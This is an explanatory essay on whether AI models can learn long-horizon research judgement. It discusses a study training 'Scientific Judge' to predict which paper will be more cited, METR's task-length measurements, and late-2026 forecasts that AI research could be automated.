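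Most of those citations took months or years to accumulate, but the model got its answer at once. A person can read two 200-word abstracts in less than two minutes. The biologist would need tens of thousands of careers to see as many results from her own projects as the model did. This is the clearest evidence that a long feedback delay doesn't have to mean a long effective horizon.

The larger of the two main models, which Tong and colleagues call Scientific Judge, improved from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent accuracy. The researchers showed it every pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it picked the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. It scored 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, after the period covered by its training data. Versions of the model trained only on computer science also improved at judging papers in mathematics and physics. The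 gains remained when both papers had links to the same faculty member or covered similar topics, so the models weren't simply learning to recognise famous authors and fashionable subjects.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 per cent without this training. That fits the optimistic view that a general model learns much of what it needs for long-horizon judgement from ordinary text. However, its training data may also have mentioned the later success of some of the older papers, in which case it could have answered part of the test from memory.

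The conference and grant reviewers, whose ratings barely predicted citations, had a harder task than Scientific Judge, so it is unfair to compare them with these scores that look far better. They had to distinguish between papers or applications that were mostly good enough to accept or fund, while Tong and colleagues chose Scientific Judge's pairs for their large differences in citations.

Citations are also a limited target because, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, some important papers attract few at first. The papers from 2025 had not been out long, so that test measured early attention rather than lasting influence. Scientific Judge also picked the paper with better conference reviews 88.5 per cent of the time and the one with more online attention 86.3 per cent of the time. It may have learned something about quality that all three measures share, or what kind of abstract people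 like, but neither would show whether the findings hold up. The archive also leaves out projects that never produced a paper, which are the ones the biologist would most like to avoid.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of Scientific Judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. A panel of three language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained model 81.5 per cent of the time. When an ordinary model with no training on citations did the judging during training, the figure was 73.0 per cent, so most of the gain didn't depend on anything the judge had learned from citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the study shows that a model can learn to propose research that an evaluator prefers, but it gives much less evidence about whether the projects would succeed.

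### Task length and judgement in late 2026

AI systems have improved very quickly on tasks with answers that someone can check. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that would take a person 12 hours, more than double the task length for a model released ten weeks earlier. The estimate was very rough (5 to 66 hours) because METR's tests contained few tasks that long.

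*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that by November the figure was about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A model that completes a week-long programming task hasn't necessarily learned from feedback that took a week to arrive.

How easily work can be checked seems to matter a great deal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would complete half of the software tasks that take people years or decades, provided the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas. At 90 per cent reliability, it predicted task lengths of hours or days. Ordinary work is messier, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at an 80 per cent success rate, projections based on METR's measure were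 33 times as long as the task lengths OpenAI reported from its own use of AI and 41 times as long as those Google reported. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

METR's own update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for research judgement, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

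This is a reason for caution about using such models as evaluators, because they struggled to tell good work from bad. But METR's staff could judge the designs without waiting years for the outcomes, so the results concern judgement that is hard to check automatically and don't test the effect of delay. Models might improve quickly at such tasks if developers trained them on enough expert opinions, although the models would then learn the experts' mistakes too.

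METR (2026) made a similar distinction in its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It found the model substantially better than an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

Forecasters don't necessarily expect this gap to last. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and its guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers good enough to replace the best human ones, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, three of them had warned in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that it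 was unclear what task length, if any, would correspond to automating even a company's programming. They have since relied more on how much AI speeds up the people who use it.

AI research may suit learners with short horizons unusually well, because many of its experiments finish within hours or days. A company can also benefit from systems that run those experiments while its senior researchers still choose the research directions.
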